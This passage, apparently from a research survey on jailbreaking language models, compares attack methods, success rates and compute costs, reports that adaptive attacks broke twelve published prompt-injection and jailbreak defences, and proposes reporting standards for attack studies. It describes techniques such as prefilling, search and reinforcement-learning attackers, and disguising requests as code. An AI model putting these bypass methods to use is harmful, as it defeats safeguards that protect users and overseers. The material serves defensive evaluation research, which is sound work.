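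The paper compares the full set of attacks with three faster tests: plain prompting, which sends the request unchanged; prefilling, which starts the model's answer with a compliant opening; and an embedding attack. On one H100 processor, the full set took 1,731 seconds per request, the embedding attack about 5 seconds, and the other two about 1 second each. For 300 requests, that is six days per model for the full set and 25 minutes for the embedding attack. The paper claims to cut computing time by three orders of magnitude, which is true of plain prompting, but the embedding attack cuts it by a factor of about 350.

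| Comparison | Ranking the models | Predicting success rates with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of Llama-3-8B | Plain prompting at least as good as the others | Plain prompting worst, with a correlation of 0.62 |
| Six model families | Plain prompting best, with a rank correlation of 0.94; the others reached 0.79 and 0.90 | Plain prompting poor |
| Llama-3-8B after 1 to 300 steps of circuit-breaker training | Plain prompting best | Roughly linear for all three |
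| Fewer than 50 requests | Embedding attack better than plain prompting | Embedding attack and prefilling better than plain prompting |

The 0.94 is a Spearman correlation. On Kendall's measure, which counts pairs of models in the right order, plain prompting scored 0.83 across families, and the other tests scored 0.61 and 0.73. If there are no ties, 0.83 means plain prompting put about 91% of pairs in the right order.

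Plain prompting usually worked less than 5% of the time on all but the weakest models, so measuring its success rate takes many requests. If a model complies with 2% of plain requests, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 50 contains no successes, and the model then looks the same as one that never complies. With 300 requests, that chance is 0.2%.

These correlations are better evidence than the one Xhonneux and colleagues reported between embedding attacks and GCG. They support using a low-compute test to choose which models or checkpoints to evaluate fully, but they are weak evidence that embedding attacks and token searches explore a shared landscape. Plain prompting ranked the models best even though it involves no search, so all three correlations could arise because some models refuse more readily than others, without any similarity in the shape of the loss.

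A test within one model would be more informative. If an embedding attack and GCG succeed quickly on the same requests, even among requests with the same initial probability of refusal, then the two searches probably face related obstacles. Beyer and colleagues compared success rates between models, so their results do not show whether this pattern holds.

If a developer trains against one of these low-compute tests, the test may also stop predicting robustness, because it is easy to teach a model to refuse plain requests more often without making it harder to jailbreak.

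### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, using the methods they expected to work best against each one. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table leaves out attacks by people, which are discussed after it.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
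|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | As above | Gradient search | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Changes internal activations through training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on injected instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
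| MetaSecAlign | Trains on injected instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Search | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

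Only RPO and circuit breakers were built mainly against jailbreaks. The other ten defend against prompt injection.

The search attack keeps a pool of attempts and uses a language model to improve the promising ones, based on feedback from the system under attack. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes a text, receives the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. Training over many sessions adjusts the attacking model's weights.

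Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants beat every challenge. On a selected subset of the challenges, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The second figure combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it does not mean that a typical person outperforms the search attack.

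The team ran GCG, a gradient search, only against RPO, where it scored two points below reinforcement learning. They considered gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly. Their study doesn't show that GCG would have failed against the other 11 defences, and so small a difference on one defence is weak evidence of which method is stronger.

Against RPO and circuit breakers, the reinforcement-learning attacker's score combined a safety classifier's output with the model's perplexity on the harmful target text. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean target loss, so the attacker was partly optimizing the same quantity as GCG. But it rewrote whole passages, while GCG swaps single tokens. A suffix that no single swap improves may be easy to improve by rewriting a paragraph, so ruggedness in token space depends on the moves the attacker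 can make.

Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attacks on circuit breakers could not show whether readable text would break the defence. The reinforcement-learning attack used readable text and broke the defence on every HarmBench request tested.

An attacker that optimises a score will also exploit the score's faults. Against StruQ, an attack learned to repeat a string many times. Models tend to echo repeated text, so the attack scored highly without meaningfully succeeding. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. Chao and colleagues reduce the same risk by forbidding entrants to use JailbreakBench's official judge when developing an attack or defence.

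### Strength, stability, cost and transfer in 2026

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using 200 HarmBench requests. The table shows six of the attacks.

| Attack | Method | Mean success on ten models | Mean success after transfer | Stability score β | Tokens used per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites the request and hides it in another task | 66.6% | 32.3% | 0.44 | 5,682 |
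| ActorBreaker | Leads up to the request over several turns | 61.4% | 30.6% | 0.15 | 81,789 |
| LLM-Adaptive | Handwritten template and optimised suffix | 57.7% | 43.4% | 0.03 | 444,005 |
| CodeAttacker | Presents the request as code | 54.6% | 18.0% | 0.06 | 889 |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutates existing templates | 52.2% | 7.8% | 0.24 | 15,959 |
| PAIR | Has another model revise the prompt | 50.2% | 28.4% | 0.31 | 74,162 |

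The transfer figures come from prompts made on four source models and tested on three others. The token counts are for Llama-3-8B. No attack is best on every measure. CodeAttacker comes within about 12 points of the highest success rate while using very few tokens.

An attack's average success rate across models can be misleading. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on at least 91% of requests to each of six models and at most 5% to each of the other four, so its mean of 58% is far from its success rate on any one model.

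The stability score, β, measures how unpredictable an attack's outcome is, much as the confidence term does for the next token. Xu and colleagues made ten prompts for each of 12 questions, and the β values they list match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no outcomes, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Although they meant a low β to show that an attack is reliable, β is zero both when all ten attempts succeed and when all ten fail, and it is 0.3 for a success rate of either 10% or 90%.

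This comparison does not include GCG. Xu and colleagues describe LLM-Adaptive as gradient-based, but Chao and colleagues classify the same attack as random search that needs only next-token probabilities. LLM-Adaptive's results are therefore evidence about token search in general, not about the value of gradients.

*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GCG and other attacks on small models inside an agent, a system that plans, stores memories and uses tools. On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B, GCG never succeeded, while AutoDAN succeeded on 76% and the average over nine attacks was 34%. Zero successes in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Wang and colleagues had reached 59% with 1,000 steps of GCG on the earlier Llama-3-8B, so the new result may reflect a weaker search or the agent's extra text as well as a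 more resistant model.

The same model complied with only 2.5% of the plain harmful requests in XSTest, so a model can look very safe in a plain test and still fail on three-quarters of requests under one attack. This is consistent with the rankings of Beyer and colleagues, because a test that takes little compute can rank models correctly without predicting how often a strong attack will succeed.

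Mia and colleagues also tested 16 defences and found that low attack success rates often came with refusals of harmless requests or longer running times. Prompt Guard stopped every attack but also refused every harmless XSTest request. Paraphrasing the input cut the average attack success to 0.7% but made Llama refuse a third of the harmless requests. SmoothLLM reduced AutoDAN's success from 76% to 48% and took more than four times as long as the undefended system. AutoDAN produces readable prompts, so its resistance to SmoothLLM's scrambling fits the earlier results on PAIR.

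### From small open models to leading ones

Most of the geometric evidence comes from open models of about 7 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024. Size may not be the main obstacle to applying it to other models. Across six model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, Mazeika and colleagues found that robustness did not correlate with size within a family but differed greatly between families. They attribute these differences to training data and methods.

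In experiments by Xu and colleagues, LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama-3-8B, 5% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none to o1-mini. Some of this drop could reflect the attacker's access rather than changes in training, since a suffix search works best when the provider reveals token probabilities. ReNeLLM, which needs only text, still succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% to o1-mini. These models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date.

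The newer models might also have seen the benchmark during training. To test this, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench. Attack success fell by an average of 27.9 points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on requests the models had not seen. Attacks still succeeded more often against the fine-tuned models than against o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that exposure to the benchmark explains only part of the newer models' advantage.

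Some of the mathematics applies to any model that chooses tokens with a softmax. In such models, confident predictions have low relative sharpness at the last layer, and optimised vectors need converting to text. Success rates, the widths of safety basins and the number of steps an attack needs were measured on particular models, and there is little reason to expect the same values in others.

The target loss itself also needs rethinking for models that reason before they answer. If r is a possible reasoning text, the probability of a compliant opening a after prompt x is

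p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

An attacker cannot sum over every possible reasoning trace r, so they must estimate the loss from samples or choose a target inside the reasoning. The suffix may then work by changing the reasoning, even if the loss looks flat for any one fixed r.

Attacks on agents may cause harm outside the final answer. In experiments by Mia and colleagues, an attack called TRACE raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, while the share of harmful final answers fell from 13.5% to 11.5%. A loss defined on the opening of the final answer would reflect almost none of the increase in unsafe plans.

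### What a study of attack geometry should report

Many disagreements about flat and sharp attacks come from details missing in the studies. Studies that report the following would be much easier to compare.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Space | Whether the study varies tokens, embeddings, activations or weights, and which layers |
| Loss | Whose loss it is (the attacker's target or the refusal), the target's length, and whether the loss is a sum or a mean |
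| Radius | The loss at several distances, in both random and worst-case directions, with the distance to the nearest real token for embeddings |
| Normalisation | How the measure treats the scale of weights and features, with unscaled values beside any curve scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Attack strength | Steps, candidates, restarts, tries per request, stopping rule and final loss |
| Outcome | The judge, its error rate on a sample labelled by people, and the success rate without an attack |

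The attack should also continue for some time after its first success, so that the measurements don't end near the peak in sharpness between refusal and compliance.

A study should control for confidence by comparing attacks, or aligned and unaligned models, at equal values of the confidence term. It should then focus on any difference in curvature that remains.

Results should also include failed attacks. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed and end with a confidence term of 0.02, while the other 60 stall at 0.5. The average over the successes alone is 0.02, which would make jailbreaks look flat, but the average over all 100 is 0.31. Reporting the loss each attack reached, for both groups, would show whether the sharp cases are a different kind of attack or searches that stopped too early.
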